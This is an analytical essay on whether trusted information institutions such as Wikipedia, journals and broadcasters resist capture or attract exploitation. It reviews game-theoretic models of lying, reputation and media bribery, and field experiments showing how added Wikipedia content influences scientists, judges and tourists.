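# Do healthy information ecosystems resist capture, or does quality attract exploitation?

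## What capture means, and two rival predictions

Wikipedia, the online encyclopedia that volunteers write and edit, has more than 300 language editions, which share a few core rules. The most important are that articles should be neutral and that readers should be able to check each claim against a published source. Under those rules, the English edition grew more reliable over two decades. The Croatian edition had the same rules, but *Governance Capture in a Self-Governing Community* (Kharazian, Starbird and Hill, 2024) reports that a small group of administrators controlled it from at least 2011 until 2020, slanting its articles towards the far right and blocking editors who objected.

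The same question arises for any institution that people trust for information. A good reputation makes an institution worth capturing, because people tend to trust whatever it publishes. But institutions mostly earn such reputations by checking what they publish, and this checking also helps prevent capture. It is not obvious which effect is stronger.

### What counts as capture

An information ecosystem is the set of institutions, people and rules through which a society produces, checks and passes on information. It includes broadcasters, encyclopedias, scientific journals, online platforms and, increasingly, AI assistants. Capture is lasting control of an information institution by an interest that turns it away from its stated purpose. Exploitation is broader and covers any use of an institution's credibility for ends outside that purpose. A company that slips a flattering paragraph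 into an encyclopedia article exploits the encyclopedia without capturing it. Resilience is an institution's ability to keep attacks from succeeding, or to recover after one succeeds. By this definition even Croatian Wikipedia had some resilience, since volunteers eventually forced many of the administrators out, though it took them about ten years.

The word "capture" comes from the economics of regulation, where it describes agencies that end up serving the industries they oversee. New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?* quotes a careful definition by the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and David Moss of Harvard Business School, in which an industry, by its own intent and action, repeatedly steers regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. Applied to information institutions, this definition excludes a single successful hoax, because capture must be repeated,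 and honest error or incompetence, because capture must be intended.

Carpenter concedes in ProMarket that "the public interest" is the weak point in the definition of capture and suggests, as one remedy, looking for it in the statutes Congress has passed. For an encyclopedia or a broadcaster, a stated purpose can be used in the same way. It is a standard independent of the dispute, so critics cannot call an institution captured merely because they dislike what it publishes.

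Some definitions are narrower. In *The Architecture of Media Capture*, the media scholar Marius Dragomir (2026) reserves the term for countries where most or all news media work as part of a cartel of government and business. This definition suits Dragomir's subject, whole media systems, but it would exclude a single captured institution in an otherwise free country.

Capture also comes in degrees. Moss and Carpenter call it weak when a regulator serves the public less well than it could but still does more good than harm, and strong when the regulation does net harm. They suspect that strong capture is far less common. A broadcaster that goes easy on ministers but reports everything else accurately would be weakly captured. Carpenter adds that there are no agreed measurements or warning signs for capture, and both complain that most people who allege it never rigorously establish a causal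 claim. The same complaint applies to much writing about captured media.

### Four routes of attack

Takeover is capture through the positions, rules or ownership that govern an institution. In 2001, for example, the gas company Gazprom seized NTV, Russia's leading independent television network, after tax investigations and the forced exile of its owner.

Planting means placing false or slanted content in a trusted source without controlling that source. Paper mills, businesses that sell fabricated or low-quality research papers or authorship credit on them, do this to scientific journals. After buying a rival, Hindawi, the publisher Wiley retracted nearly 11,000 papers it suspected came from mills, according to *Machine learning based screening of potential paper mill publications in cancer research* (Scancar, Byrne and colleagues, 2026).

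Starvation weakens an institution by removing its money, staff, contributors or audience. A government does this when it moves state advertising from critical newspapers to friendly ones.

Imitation means borrowing the name or look of a trusted source in order to be believed. For example, *Scientific fraud and dubious publication practices* (2025) describes journals that pretend to have a peer-review process.

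Good checking helps most directly against planting. It may also help against takeover, if the people who check content can also challenge the people in charge. It does almost nothing against starvation, because even a scrupulous newsroom cannot stop a parliament from cutting its budget. Imitators work outside the real institution, so its internal standards don't stop them, and a better reputation gives them more to copy.

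### Who checks, and who gains

At a public broadcaster, editors check material before it goes out, and a supervisory board is supposed to shield them from politicians. The governing party is the obvious beneficiary of capturing the broadcaster. Dragomir argues that where audiences trust the broadcaster, capture gives that party a propaganda platform with the credibility of a public institution. The usual method is to change how board members are chosen and then fill the board with loyalists.

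Wikipedia mostly checks edits after they are published. Almost anyone can change an article or undo someone else's change. Editors argue out disagreements on a public discussion page and, if that fails, before the wider community, while elected administrators can block people who break the rules. All of this depends on having enough volunteers to check edits. Those who gain by distorting its content include nationalists with a version of history to promote and firms that pay for favourable articles.

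At a peer-reviewed journal, an editor rejects weak manuscripts and sends the rest to other researchers for criticism. If serious faults emerge after publication, the journal can retract the paper by publishing a notice that nobody should rely on it. Researchers whose careers depend on their publication count have a reason to cheat, and the paper mills that serve them earn tens of millions of dollars a year.

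On a moderated platform, such as a discussion forum or a review site, users post, then moderators, software and other users' votes determine what stays up and how many people see it. Sellers want good reviews and campaigners want an audience. Kharazian and colleagues cite research on activists who exploited Reddit's points system to make anti-feminist posts prominent.

### Two hypotheses that can fail

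If an institution faces *A* attacks in a year and a share *p* of them succeed, the number of successful attacks is *S = A × p*.

If quality protects against capture, *S* should fall as quality rises. Better institutions have more people looking, clearer rules and quicker correction, so fewer attacks succeed. The hypothesis fails if good institutions suffer at least as many successful attacks as poor ones.

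If quality attracts exploitation, both *A* and *S* should rise with an institution's trust and reach. There are reasons to expect at least attempts to rise. Large audiences are known to draw well-meaning contributors to online communities, and Kharazian and colleagues argue that they draw ill-meaning ones for the same reason. Paper mills can also charge more for a place in a journal with a higher impact factor, a measure of how often other papers cite it. The hypothesis fails entirely if attempts do not rise, and is half right if attempts rise but successes do not.

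In that last case, both hypotheses are partly right. Suppose an obscure website faces 100 attempts a year and 10% succeed, which makes 10 successful attacks. The site then improves, becomes widely trusted, and faces 300 attempts a year. Successful attacks fall to 6 if 2% of attempts succeed, but rise to 15 if 5% do. Either way, the site attracts more attempts and blocks a larger share of them. Successful attacks increase only if *A* grows by a larger factor than *p* shrinks, so predicting the outcome requires evidence about both attempts and success rates.

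*S* can fall while harm rises, because each successful attack on a trusted site may reach more people. If the obscure site had 1,000 readers and the trusted one has 100,000, then 6 successes on the trusted site may mislead far more people than 10 did on the obscure one.

Quality and reputation can also differ. An institution that has let its standards slip may keep its audience's trust for years, and during that time it is as valuable to attackers as before but easier to capture. Researchers can also compare institutions that differ in quality but are equally worth attacking. The Croatian and Serbian Wikipedias had readerships of about the same size and similar appeal to nationalists, yet only the Croatian edition was captured, so value to attackers cannot fully explain the outcome.

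### Whether quality builds on itself

Both hypotheses treat quality as fixed while attackers respond to it. Owen Cotton-Barratt and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, which researches the transition to advanced AI, argue in *AI impacts on epistemics* (April 2026) that quality changes too, and tends to keep changing in the direction it started. By "epistemics" they mean how people make sense of the world and work out what is true. People who already have good information and reasoning tools find it easier to recognise better ones, while people with bad ones find it harder, especially if someone is working to keep things that way. Forethought had briefly described this mechanism in *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024), arguing that people often choose the truth when the choice is clear, but from a poor enough start they cannot see which methods lead towards it.

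Cotton-Barratt and Hadshar offer the Scientific Revolution and the Enlightenment as cases of self-reinforcing improvement. As examples of self-reinforcing decline, they cite cults that make members cut off sceptical friends and family, and Scientology, which presents psychiatry's rejection of its claims as evidence of a conspiracy. They think AI adds more feedback loops. Later models learn from text that today's models generate, so accuracy and error both carry forward. Early AI systems also shape what users expect, and so which later systems will sell.

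They concede that some forces limit how far information can improve or degrade. Degrading a society's information takes willing accomplices, and greater distortion is likely to provoke more opposition. Keeping information good also takes effort, and people have little incentive to keep guarding an environment that works. As conditions improve, deception becomes more sophisticated, and as they worsen, people lose trust and invent new ways of checking information. Information can only get so good, because some things are too complex or uncertain to know. It can only get so bad, because people are not endlessly suggestible and can often compare what they hear with reality or with what other countries report.

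Cotton-Barratt and Hadshar nonetheless think it "decently likely" that epistemics will become much better or much worse than in the past, because AI weakens the forces that limit such changes. Automated labour makes it easier to keep pushing in one direction, and AI changes people's and institutions' surroundings faster than they can adapt. In a footnote, they allow that the self-reinforcing change may be stronger for the worse than for the better. They also describe software that traces where a claim or an image came from, which is hard to fake, as a tool that favours the defender however fast things change.

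This is a sketch of mechanisms, with no estimate of their strength, and the historical examples are cases where a loop took hold. But it does lead to a prediction about capture. If quality reinforces itself, institutions that start out alike should drift apart, as the English and Croatian Wikipedias did, though one pair is not much evidence. If deception keeps pace with improvement, they should stay closer together. The point about incentives is a problem for the idea that quality protects institutions, because it implies that a long run of good years can leave one poorly guarded.

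### Two traps in the evidence

Researchers can count only detected attacks. In cancer research, publishers had retracted 2,270 papers as paper-mill products by June 2025. Scancar and colleagues trained a language model on the titles and abstracts of nearly all of these, then ran it on 2.6 million cancer papers from 1999 to 2024. It flagged 261,245, just under 10%. A flag is not proof of fraud, and the model classified only 91% of test papers correctly. But even if nine in ten flags were wrong, the remaining papers would outnumber the retractions by more than eleven to one. Because its paper-mill examples came from mills already caught, the model may also miss papers from mills that write differently.

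Failed attempts are even harder to count. Editors reject most paper-mill manuscripts, according to the *Journal of Global Health's GUidelines for Authors on Requesting and DIsclosing changes* (2026), and rejected manuscripts seldom leave a public record. The share of manuscripts submitted to journals that come from paper mills is largely unknown, with reported figures ranging from 2% to 46%.

Even the total number of retractions is uncertain. For 2024, *Mapping Academic Integrity* (2025) counts over 10,000, while *Can I trust this paper?* (2025) gives about 5,000. A rising total doesn't necessarily mean more fraud, since part of the increase may come from efforts to fight it. *How Ten Publishers Retract Research* (2026) warns that differences between publishers can reflect policy and practice as well as misconduct. At the extreme, people who capture an institution also control its records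 and can silence anyone who would report problems, so the institution appears to have none.

Attention is the other trap, because more people read a famous journal and so more people can spot its mistakes. Retractions rise steeply with a journal's prestige, and *Deep impact*, a review of research on journal rank, finds support for two explanations, that pressure to publish in top journals makes the work less reliable and that visibility exposes more of the errors.

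The neurobiologist Björn Brembs (2018), in *Prestigious Science Journals Struggle to Reach Even Average Reliability*, doubts that visibility matters much. If prestigious journals had more retractions because they had more readers, prestige should predict citations even better than retractions, since citing a paper is far easier than forcing a journal to withdraw one. But journal rank accounts for about 20% of the variation in citations and nearly 80% of the variation in retractions. This comparison is not decisive, because it assumes that people who cite papers and people who hunt for fraud spread their attention across journals in the same way, and a fraud hunter may well start with the famous ones. Brembs accepts that there is no strong case either way.

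Both traps usually make well-guarded and well-known institutions look more heavily exploited, relative to others, than they are. A finding that trusted institutions suffer fewer successful attacks therefore deserves more weight than an equally large finding that they suffer more.

Brembs avoids the problem by setting aside retractions, which cover only about 0.05% of the literature, and examining unretracted papers for signs of poor method, such as small samples or misreported statistics. This removes most of the effect of attention, but it also changes what is being measured, because a small sample may come from a fraudster or from an honest researcher with a small grant.

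## What formal models predict

Records of attacks on trusted institutions miss most of the attacks that fail. Formal models avoid this problem because they calculate how often attacks happen and succeed from assumptions about what each side wants and can do. But the results depend on those assumptions, and economists and philosophers of science have made very different ones.

### Lying and checking

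The inspection game is the simplest model of a source that may lie and a reader who may check. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) describes its usual form, in which an inspector with limited resources tries to verify that someone with a motive to break a rule is keeping it. Here the reader is the inspector. The reader loses *k* by checking a claim and *L*, which is larger, by believing a lie. The source gains *G* from an undetected lie and loses *P* if the reader catches it. A check always exposes a lie.

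| | Source is honest | Source lies |
|---|---|---|
| **Reader checks** | reader −*k*, source 0 | reader −*k*, source −*P* |
| **Reader does not check** | reader 0, source 0 | reader −*L*, source +*G* |

No fixed pair of choices is stable. If the source always lied, the reader would always check, so the source would stop lying. The reader would then stop checking, and the source would start lying again. *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) gives the general result that the game has a single equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither side can do better by changing only its own. In this equilibrium, the source lies with some probability *x* and the reader checks with some probability *y*.

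Each side's probability must make the other side indifferent between its options. A reader who checks loses *k* for certain, while one who doesn't loses *L* with probability *x*, so their expected losses are equal when *x = k/L*. A source that lies expects (1 − *y*)*G* − *yP*, while an honest one gets 0, so the two are equal when *y = G/(G + P)*.

The source's lying rate depends only on the reader's payoffs, and the reader's checking rate depends only on the source's. *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (2025) treats this as the key finding about such games. In that paper's version, an offender keeps the gain even when caught, which makes the checking rate *G/P*, but each rate still depends only on the other side's payoffs.

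When *k* = 1, *L* = 20 and *P* = 40, the source lies 5% of the time. If *G* is 10, the reader checks 20% of claims. If the source becomes more influential and *G* doubles to 20, the source still lies 5% of the time, but the reader checks 33% of claims. Undetected lies fall from 4% of claims to 3.3%. In this game, a source in a more valuable position lies no more often, and fewer of its lies succeed because the reader checks more.

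Heavier penalties reduce checking but not lying. Doubling *P* to 80 while *G* is 10 leaves the lying rate at 5% and cuts the checking rate to 11%, because the reader can be less vigilant. Halving the cost of a check halves the lying rate to 2.5%.

All of this requires readers to notice that the temptation to lie has grown. If they still check only 20% of claims out of habit after *G* has risen to 20, a lie earns 20 with probability 80% and loses 40 with probability 20%, for an average gain of 16 − 8 = 8. Honesty still earns nothing, so every source in this position does better by lying, and the lying rate rises from 5% to 100%. It stays there until readers notice and check more. They may be slow to notice with a trusted source, since trusting a source largely means not checking it.

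A checker who can make a binding promise does better than one who decides case by case. In *Recursive Inspection Games*, the inspector has a fixed number of inspections to spread over a longer period, and the other side can count them. If the inspector can commit to the right random schedule, the other side obeys the law for as long as inspections remain. In the example above, a journal that committed to checking slightly more than a third of its papers would make lying unprofitable and cut it from 5% to zero. The promise is hard to keep, because a checker who finds nothing year after year has a strong incentive to stop.

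### Buying a good name

Unlike the players in the inspection game, real audiences remember past lies. A good reputation is therefore worth money, and someone might want to buy one.

In *What's in a Name?* (1999), Tadelis modelled firms whose only asset is their name, in a market where customers cannot see a name change hands. Firms always trade names in this market, and there is no equilibrium in which only good firms buy good names. In such an equilibrium, customers would fully trust any firm with a good name, so a bad firm would profit by buying one. In *Firm Reputation with Hidden Information* (2001), Tadelis found that the price of a name rises after a success and falls after a failure, but that better firms still cannot set themselves apart by buying better names.

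*Who Wants a Good Reputation?* (George Mailath and Larry Samuelson, 1998) models which firms buy which reputations. "Competent" firms can choose between high and low quality, while "inept" firms can only produce low quality. Competent firms are most likely to buy an average reputation, hoping to build it up. Inept firms buy either low reputations or high ones, and they run the high ones down.

A rough calculation shows why a buyer might want a trusted name without intending to maintain its reputation. Suppose the name brings in 10 more a year than an unknown one, and that once standards drop, the audience's trust and the extra income both shrink by a fifth each year. The new owner collects 10, then 8, then 6.4 and so on, for a total of 50. An honest owner who spends 8 of the 10 on maintaining standards keeps 2 a year and needs 25 years to make as much. If the audience noticed faster and trust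 halved each year, the new owner would make only 20, so a trusted name is worth more to this kind of buyer when the audience is slow to notice.

These models describe secret sales, but many takeovers happen in public. Russian viewers could learn that Gazprom had seized NTV and discount its news. The models fit better where control changes quietly, for example when a new owner keeps the old title and most of the staff. They may also understate the danger for information institutions, because readers of a false history may never find out that it is false, whereas buyers of a bad appliance soon notice the problem.

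### How a reputation wears out

An institution can also damage its own reputation without any sale. Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2003), in *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations*, studied a long-lived player who meets a succession of short-lived ones. In a news version of their example, a broadcaster either reports carefully or cuts corners each day, and that day's viewers either rely on it or don't. Careful work earns the broadcaster 2 if viewers rely on it and 0 if they don't, while careless work earns 3 if they do and 1 if they don't. Cutting corners therefore earns 1 more that day whatever viewers do. Viewers never see the effort, only a result that is more likely to be good if the work was careful.

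Viewers think the broadcaster may be a committed type that always works carefully. An ordinary broadcaster therefore has a reason to work carefully, since good results make it look committed. Drew Fudenberg and David Levine had already shown that a patient player can earn about as much from such a reputation as from a binding promise. Cripps and colleagues proved that the effect is temporary unless careful work is in the broadcaster's immediate interest, because viewers almost surely learn eventually that it is not the committed type.

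The reason is that a single error barely changes a strong belief. Suppose careful work produces a visible error in 10% of programmes and careless work in 30%. A viewer who is 50% sure that the broadcaster is committed, and expects any other kind to be careless, drops to 25% after one error. A viewer who starts out 99% sure drops only to 97%. A broadcaster with an excellent reputation therefore loses almost nothing from a single lapse, so it allows itself more of them, and over the years the resulting errors make it clear to viewers that it is not committed. If viewers could see the effort itself, one lapse would reveal this, and fear of that could keep the broadcaster careful permanently.

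The theorem doesn't specify how long the decline takes, so it might take a year or a century. It also doesn't apply where careful work is the best choice in the short run, perhaps because colleagues shame anyone who is sloppy. Cripps and colleagues suggest that reputations can last if something keeps renewing the audience's doubts, such as the chance that the player's type has changed. A new director whom viewers do not yet trust has good reason to impress them. This supports Cotton-Barratt and Hadshar's worry about long runs of good years and gives a mechanism for it.

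### Paying for silence

A government that wants to stop a story has to silence every outlet that has it. *Handcuffs for the Grabbing Hand?* (Besley and Prat, 2006) models how a government could do this by bribing them. In the model, *n* outlets hold proof that the government is bad. The government privately offers each one cash, or a regulation that helps the owner's other businesses, to keep quiet. An outlet earns *a* from its audience if it alone publishes, and *a/m* if *m* outlets publish.

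In Besley and Prat's model, a government that wants to suppress a story must give each of the *n* outlets a benefit worth *a*, the amount an outlet would earn as the only one to report it. An outlet won't settle for *a/n*, its earnings if all of them published, because if the others have agreed to stay silent, it can turn down the deal and have the story to itself. Each benefit costs the government *τ* times what it is worth to the outlet. This multiplier is low where the state owns the press and high where laws and courts make favours risky. The government pays the total, *n × τ × a*, only if it is less than *r*, the value of staying in power.

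Suppose silence is worth 100 to the government and each outlet's price is 30. Three outlets cost 90, so the government buys them all. Four would cost 120, so it buys none and the story comes out. If the price doubled to 60, the government could afford only one outlet. But if each outlet accepted only a share of 30, silencing any number of them would cost 30 in total, and having many outlets would give no protection.

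The government can also offer an exclusive interview to outlets that agree to suppress a story. The result is similar, because an interview shared by many outlets is worth little, while the story is worth a lot to an outlet that publishes it when the others have agreed not to.

So far the outlets are identical. Besley and Prat then let them choose how much to spend on reporting, and this version bears most directly on whether quality attracts capture. Some scandals are easy to uncover, while others take a well-staffed newsroom. Suppose each of the three best outlets can uncover the easiest 80% of scandals, the fourth-best can uncover only the easiest 20%, and nobody can uncover the hardest 20%. Only the top three can uncover the middle 60%, and the government buries those scandals because it can afford to buy off three outlets. Voters hear only about the easiest 20%, because the government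 would have to buy off a fourth outlet to bury those too.

In this version the government buys only high-quality outlets, because the others have nothing to sell. The prospect of these payments even helps fund good reporting. This is the clearest formal case for the view that quality attracts exploitation. But quality in the newsrooms just below the top also protects the public. A country with three excellent newspapers and only weak ones below them is easier to silence than a country with five good ones.

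Some evidence fits the model. Vladimiro Montesinos, who ran Peru's intelligence service under President Alberto Fujimori, kept detailed records of bribes, and the media received about a hundred times as much as judges and politicians did. Besley and Prat also compared 88 countries. Where the state owned at least 30% of the newspaper market, the head of government had been in office for 12.4 years on average, against 5.2 elsewhere. They call this evidence crude and do not read it as causal. They are right to be cautious, because leaders who stay in power longer also have more time to nationalise newspapers.

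They also point out that a country without scandals has either a very independent press, which politicians fear, or a very obedient one. The number of exposed scandals therefore cannot show how free a country's press is.

The model relies heavily on the assumptions that outlets cannot invent news and that a single outlet that publishes is enough to inform every voter. The second assumption is weak where people follow only outlets they already agree with. Besley and Prat acknowledge other models in which extra outlets increase bias, because readers want their views confirmed or reporters promote their own causes.

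### Capture without corruption

In Besley and Prat's model, the government has to pay journalists to act against their purpose, but an industry may be able to sway a scientific field without getting anyone to do so.

*Epistemic diversity and industrial selection bias* (Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto, 2023) describes and tests a 2017 model by Bennett Holman and Justin Bruner. In the model, twenty honest scientists compare two treatments, one that works 50% of the time and one that works 45% of the time. They use different methods, each of which tilts the results a little one way or the other, and they cannot tell whose method is best. A company funds the scientists whose methods already tend to favour its product, and the money lets them produce more results. Scientists also enter and leave the field over time. Even modest funding moves the community away from the better treatment.

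Holman and Bruner had in mind a real case in which drug companies funded some heart researchers who believed that suppressing irregular heartbeats would prevent heart attacks. The researchers' studies measured heartbeats and found that the drugs suppressed irregular ones. Later studies counted deaths and showed that the drugs were killing people, but by then thousands of patients had died.

The company's task is easier when the scientists' methods vary more, because it has more methods to choose from. This is a problem for the many philosophers who think diversity protects science against bias. Public money can also make things worse, because an agency that rewards productivity will favour the scientists whom industry has already made productive. Holman and Bruner found that it helps if the agency ignores industry-funded work when it judges applicants, but Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto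 doubt that agencies could identify such work reliably.

Their own model removes an unrealistic advantage that Holman and Bruner gave the company, which was knowing every scientist's bias from the start. The company must instead learn by funding people and seeing what they find. With 100 scientists and 400 rounds of funding, it still disrupted the scientific consensus, and it could reverse that consensus when methods varied widely. Adding a second funder that chose scientists at random slowed the company, and methods then had to vary more before the company could succeed. Unlike this random funder, most real proposals for funding lotteries would first screen out weak applications.

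The case against diversity is weaker than it looks. In this second model, the company can fund as many scientists as it likes in every round, and no scientist ever changes methods in response to criticism, even though mutual criticism is the main reason philosophers give for valuing diversity. The simulations show only that a range of methods offers no protection if scientists don't examine one another's methods.

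In another model, scientists reach the truth but the public is still deceived. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) bases this model on the American tobacco industry, which in 1954 sent nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policy makers a pamphlet that played up favourable research on smoking. In the model, scientists test a new treatment that is better than the old one and share their results with each other. Policy makers begin sceptical and hear from some of the scientists and from a propagandist, who invents nothing and just passes on every genuine study in which the new treatment happened to do badly.

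In one simulation, a propagandist passes on to policy makers studies that, by chance, make a new treatment look worse than it is. If the treatment works 55% of the time and each study has ten patients, about 26% of studies will show it working in fewer than half of their patients. With 20 scientists testing it, the propagandist has around five such studies to pass on in every round. In many runs, the scientists converged on the truth while the policy makers became almost certain of the opposite.

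Larger studies give the propagandist fewer misleading results to use. The share of studies that point the wrong way falls to about 13% with 100 patients per study and to below 0.1% with 1,000. Policy makers also do better when they listen to more scientists. But if the field grows and they still listen to the same number, they often do worse, because a larger field produces more misleading results.

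Weatherall and colleagues also let the propagandist run studies and publish only the convenient ones. The propagandist's best approach is then to make each study as small as possible. One trial of a thousand patients would almost certainly show that the treatment works, but a thousand trials of one patient each would yield about 450 failures to publicise. Even so, they judge that passing on other people's results is often the better strategy, since it is cheaper and harder to detect. Journalists can do some of the same damage by accident. When a journalist in the model tried to be balanced by reporting one study from each side every round, policy makers still moved towards the truth, but much more slowly.

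Selective sharing defeats the kind of checking that the inspection game describes, because a reader could check every study the propagandist sends and find each one genuine. It would help to ask how the studies were chosen, but the policy makers in the model treat the propagandist's selection as a fair sample. The model therefore probably exaggerates how badly a wary audience would fare. Weatherall and colleagues raise the possibility of discounting suspect sources but warn that some sensible-looking rules for doing so leave a community permanently split.

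### When the losing side leaves

These models leave out the possibility that careful people will quit in disgust, as they can on a volunteer project. A small threshold model shows how much the ability to quit matters.

A hypothetical encyclopedia has 50 careful editors and 50 partisans. Editors leave when their side becomes too small a share of active editors, because the majority keeps undoing their work. On each side, 25 impatient editors leave if that share falls below 45%, and 25 patient ones leave if it falls below 35%.

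Partisan administrators now block nine of the impatient careful editors. That leaves 41 careful editors out of 91, or 45.1%, and everyone else stays. When the administrators block a tenth editor, the careful share falls to 40 out of 90, or 44.4%, so the other 15 impatient editors leave. The remaining 25 careful editors are now only a third of the total, which is too few for them to stay, so after ten blocks the encyclopedia has lost all 50 of its careful editors.

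Lifting the blocks does not repair the damage. If ten editors returned, they would make up 17% of the total and would soon leave again. The recovery would last only if at least 41 of the original 50 returned at the same time.

The same arithmetic can lock in a good state. If careful administrators block ten impatient partisans, the other 40 leave. The community is then well protected against partisans who arrive one at a time, because they are heavily outnumbered, but 41 who arrived together could still establish themselves.

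Two encyclopedias that begin with identical members and rules can thus end up at opposite extremes because of a single block. An encyclopedia with 41 careful editors may read just as well as one with 50, so quality is a poor warning sign. The result depends on how easily people give up. If careful editors were willing to stay on as a 10% minority, ten blocks would change very little. Outsiders with power over the administrators can also reverse the capture, because they do not need to win a local majority. Croatian Wikipedia, where administrators blocked editors who objected, resembles the bad outcome.

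### Measures that become targets

Audiences rarely judge quality directly and rely instead on signs of it, such as a journal's impact factor, a seller's star rating or a researcher's list of publications. Goodhart's law holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people use it as a target. A publication list is some evidence of a researcher's quality as long as nobody is trying to lengthen it. When universities start hiring by it, researchers have a reason to publish more papers whether or not they have learned more, and some will buy papers from paper mills.

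In the selective-sharing model, this can harm others even if nobody cheats. A researcher with enough money for 100 patients can run one study of 100 or ten studies of 10. The ten small studies produce ten papers instead of one, but an average of 2.6 of them point the wrong way, compared with 0.13 for the single large study. Anyone who pooled all ten would have evidence as good as the large study's, but a propagandist would have about twenty times as many misleading studies to cite. Weatherall and colleagues therefore want universities to give more credit for one strong study than for many weak ones, even if the strong study finds no effect.

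Goodhart's law is the idea that quality attracts exploitation, applied to signs of quality such as ratings. The more people rely on a rating, the more there is to gain from faking it. How much the rating then degrades depends on how hard it is to fake. A rating can stay reliable under heavy use if a good one is easier to earn honestly than to fake, and anything that makes faking easier weakens it, even if honest people behave as before.

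### Where the models disagree

The models differ most sharply on whether having many independent sources helps. In Besley and Prat's model, more outlets mean more protection, but in the model by Weatherall and colleagues, a larger field of scientists can help the propagandist. The results differ because the attackers need different things. A government hiding a scandal has to silence every outlet, while a tobacco company only has to create doubt, which a few stray studies can do. A variety of sources should therefore protect a society well against censorship but poorly against manufactured controversy, unless someone also puts the whole body of evidence together.

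The models also differ on whether anyone can detect exploitation with certainty. In the inspection game, a check gives a definite answer, so readers can respond to greater temptation by checking more. In the model of Cripps and colleagues, viewers see only noisy results, and the better the institution's reputation, the less weight they give each bad result. This suggests that trust is safer where anyone can open the source behind a claim, as on Wikipedia, than where the audience must judge by results.

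The models also differ in how newcomers affect capture. Besley and Prat find that capture is harder when starting an outlet is cheap, because new entrants can create more outlets than the government can afford to buy off. In the threshold model, newcomers who join one at a time have no effect, because a new editor has to work inside an institution that partisans already control, whereas a new newspaper can publish without permission from existing ones.

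Most of the models make the questionable assumption that an attacker cannot reduce the defender's means of checking. Starvation works by reducing those means. If a government cut a broadcaster's research staff until each check cost 4 instead of 1, the lying rate in the inspection game would rise from 5% to 20%, even though liars stood to gain no more than before. The game also assumes that whoever pays for a check gets the whole benefit. If each of a million readers loses 0.01 from a lie, they lose 10,000 together, but no single reader will spend 1 to prevent it. Someone therefore has to check on everyone's behalf, which makes the checker's budget an obvious target.

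## Field experiments on influence and detection

The inspection game depends on how much a liar gains from an undetected lie and how often readers check. Field experiments can measure something close to both. Some researchers have added accurate material to Wikipedia to see how far it spreads, which hints at what an attacker could gain by planting false material. Others have planted false material themselves and counted how much of it went undetected.

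### What a Wikipedia article can change

Three teams have run randomised trials in which they added material to Wikipedia on some subjects and not on others. *Science Is Shaped by Wikipedia* (Thompson and Hanley, 2017) tested whether new chemistry articles change how scientists write. *Trial by Internet* (Thompson, Flanagan and colleagues, 2022) tested whether summaries of Irish Supreme Court cases lead judges to cite those cases, and *User-Generated Content Shapes Judicial Reasoning* (Thompson, Luo and colleagues, 2024) analysed the same trial in more depth. *Wikipedia Matters* (Hinnosaar, Hinnosaar and colleagues, 2020) tested whether fuller pages about Spanish cities attract tourists.

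| | Chemistry | Irish case law | Spanish cities |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sample** | 43 new articles on graduate-level topics | 154 new case summaries | 240 existing pages (60 cities, 4 languages) |
| **Treatment** | Upload of about half, January 2015 | Upload of 77, 2019–2020 | Two extra paragraphs and a photo on 120 pages, August 2014 |
| **Control** | The other half, unpublished | The other 77, unpublished | 120 unaltered pages |
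| **Outcome** | Similarity of wording in later journal papers | Citations in later judgments | Hotel nights, by visitors' home country |
| **Effect** | Up 0.033 points from 1.48 | Up 23% overall, 66% in the High Court | Up 9% in the tourist season, 33% for very short pages |

For the chemistry result, Thompson and Hanley scored how closely the words in each article matched those in papers published by Elsevier, on a scale up to 100. They compared papers from the six months before the upload with papers from a six-month period that began three months after it. Similarity to the unpublished articles fell, as research moved on to other subjects, while similarity to the published ones rose slightly. The difference between the two changes was 0.033 points, about 2% of the starting similarity.

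They converted this to a number of papers by looking at the 4% of papers most similar to each article. They found about 7% more of these than expected, or 41 extra Elsevier papers per article. Elsevier publishes about 16% of the literature, so they estimate that each article influenced around 250 papers "to some extent", assuming that other publishers' authors respond in the same way. An earlier draft by Thompson and Hanley measured Wikipedia's influence differently, putting it at one word in every 830 in related papers. The direction of the effect is therefore better established than its size. A second wave of 45 econometrics articles was inconclusive because they drew less than a thirtieth as many views as the chemistry articles.

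Wikipedia's influence was strongest in the introductions of papers. Abstracts showed no clear effect, and among the other sections the influence was weakest in methods. It did not differ significantly between journals with high and low impact factors, but the Wikipedia articles were sound, so a careful editor had no reason to resist them.

Thompson and Hanley paid students $100 per Wikipedia article, and calculated that spreading ideas this way costs about $18 for each paper's worth of influence, compared with at least $2,200 through research grants. They use this to argue for funding Wikipedia, but an attacker would pay the same prices.

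The overall rise of 23% in the Irish trial is uncertain. A difference that large would appear about 7% of the time even if the articles had no effect, and Thompson and colleagues put the rise at 39% in the 2022 version. The evidence for an effect in the High Court, which hears cases first, is much stronger. The two courts above it showed no effect. The High Court has one judicial assistant for every 76 judgments, while the higher courts have one for every 26, and Thompson and colleagues suggest that time pressure explains the difference in results. That would fit the inspection game, where readers who find checking harder will tolerate a higher rate of lying, but the courts differ in other ways too.

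The wording of High Court judgments also resembled that of the summaries, even after the researchers removed direct quotations, though the statistical support for this varied with the method. Judges cited the summarised cases more often in support of their own conclusions, but there was no clear change in how often they cited them as contrasts. Thompson and colleagues take this as a sign that judges or their assistants were consulting Wikipedia themselves, since lawyers on opposing sides would have brought up both supporting and contrasting cases. This is weak evidence, because contrasting citations make up only about 2% of the total, so even a large proportional rise would be small in absolute terms.

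These effects came from a small readership. By January 2022 the 77 articles had about 57,000 views between them, roughly 740 each, while the chemistry articles averaged over 4,400 views a month. An attacker could therefore influence a court by reaching a few people, if they were the right ones. Search engines would help those people find the articles, since a search for a case by name almost always listed its Wikipedia article first. The researchers watched the articles for changes and found that other editors made only minor corrections to style and formatting. The summaries were accurate, so this doesn't prove that errors would have survived, but it gives no sign that lawyers were checking them.

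The tourism trial shows most clearly that added text has more influence where a page is short. Hotel stays rose by a third for cities whose page in the visitors' language had been very short, but did not rise where the page was already well developed. Hinnosaar and colleagues cannot tell whether the extra visitors were new to Spain or came at the expense of other Spanish cities, but a hotel owner who embellished a city's page could benefit in either case.

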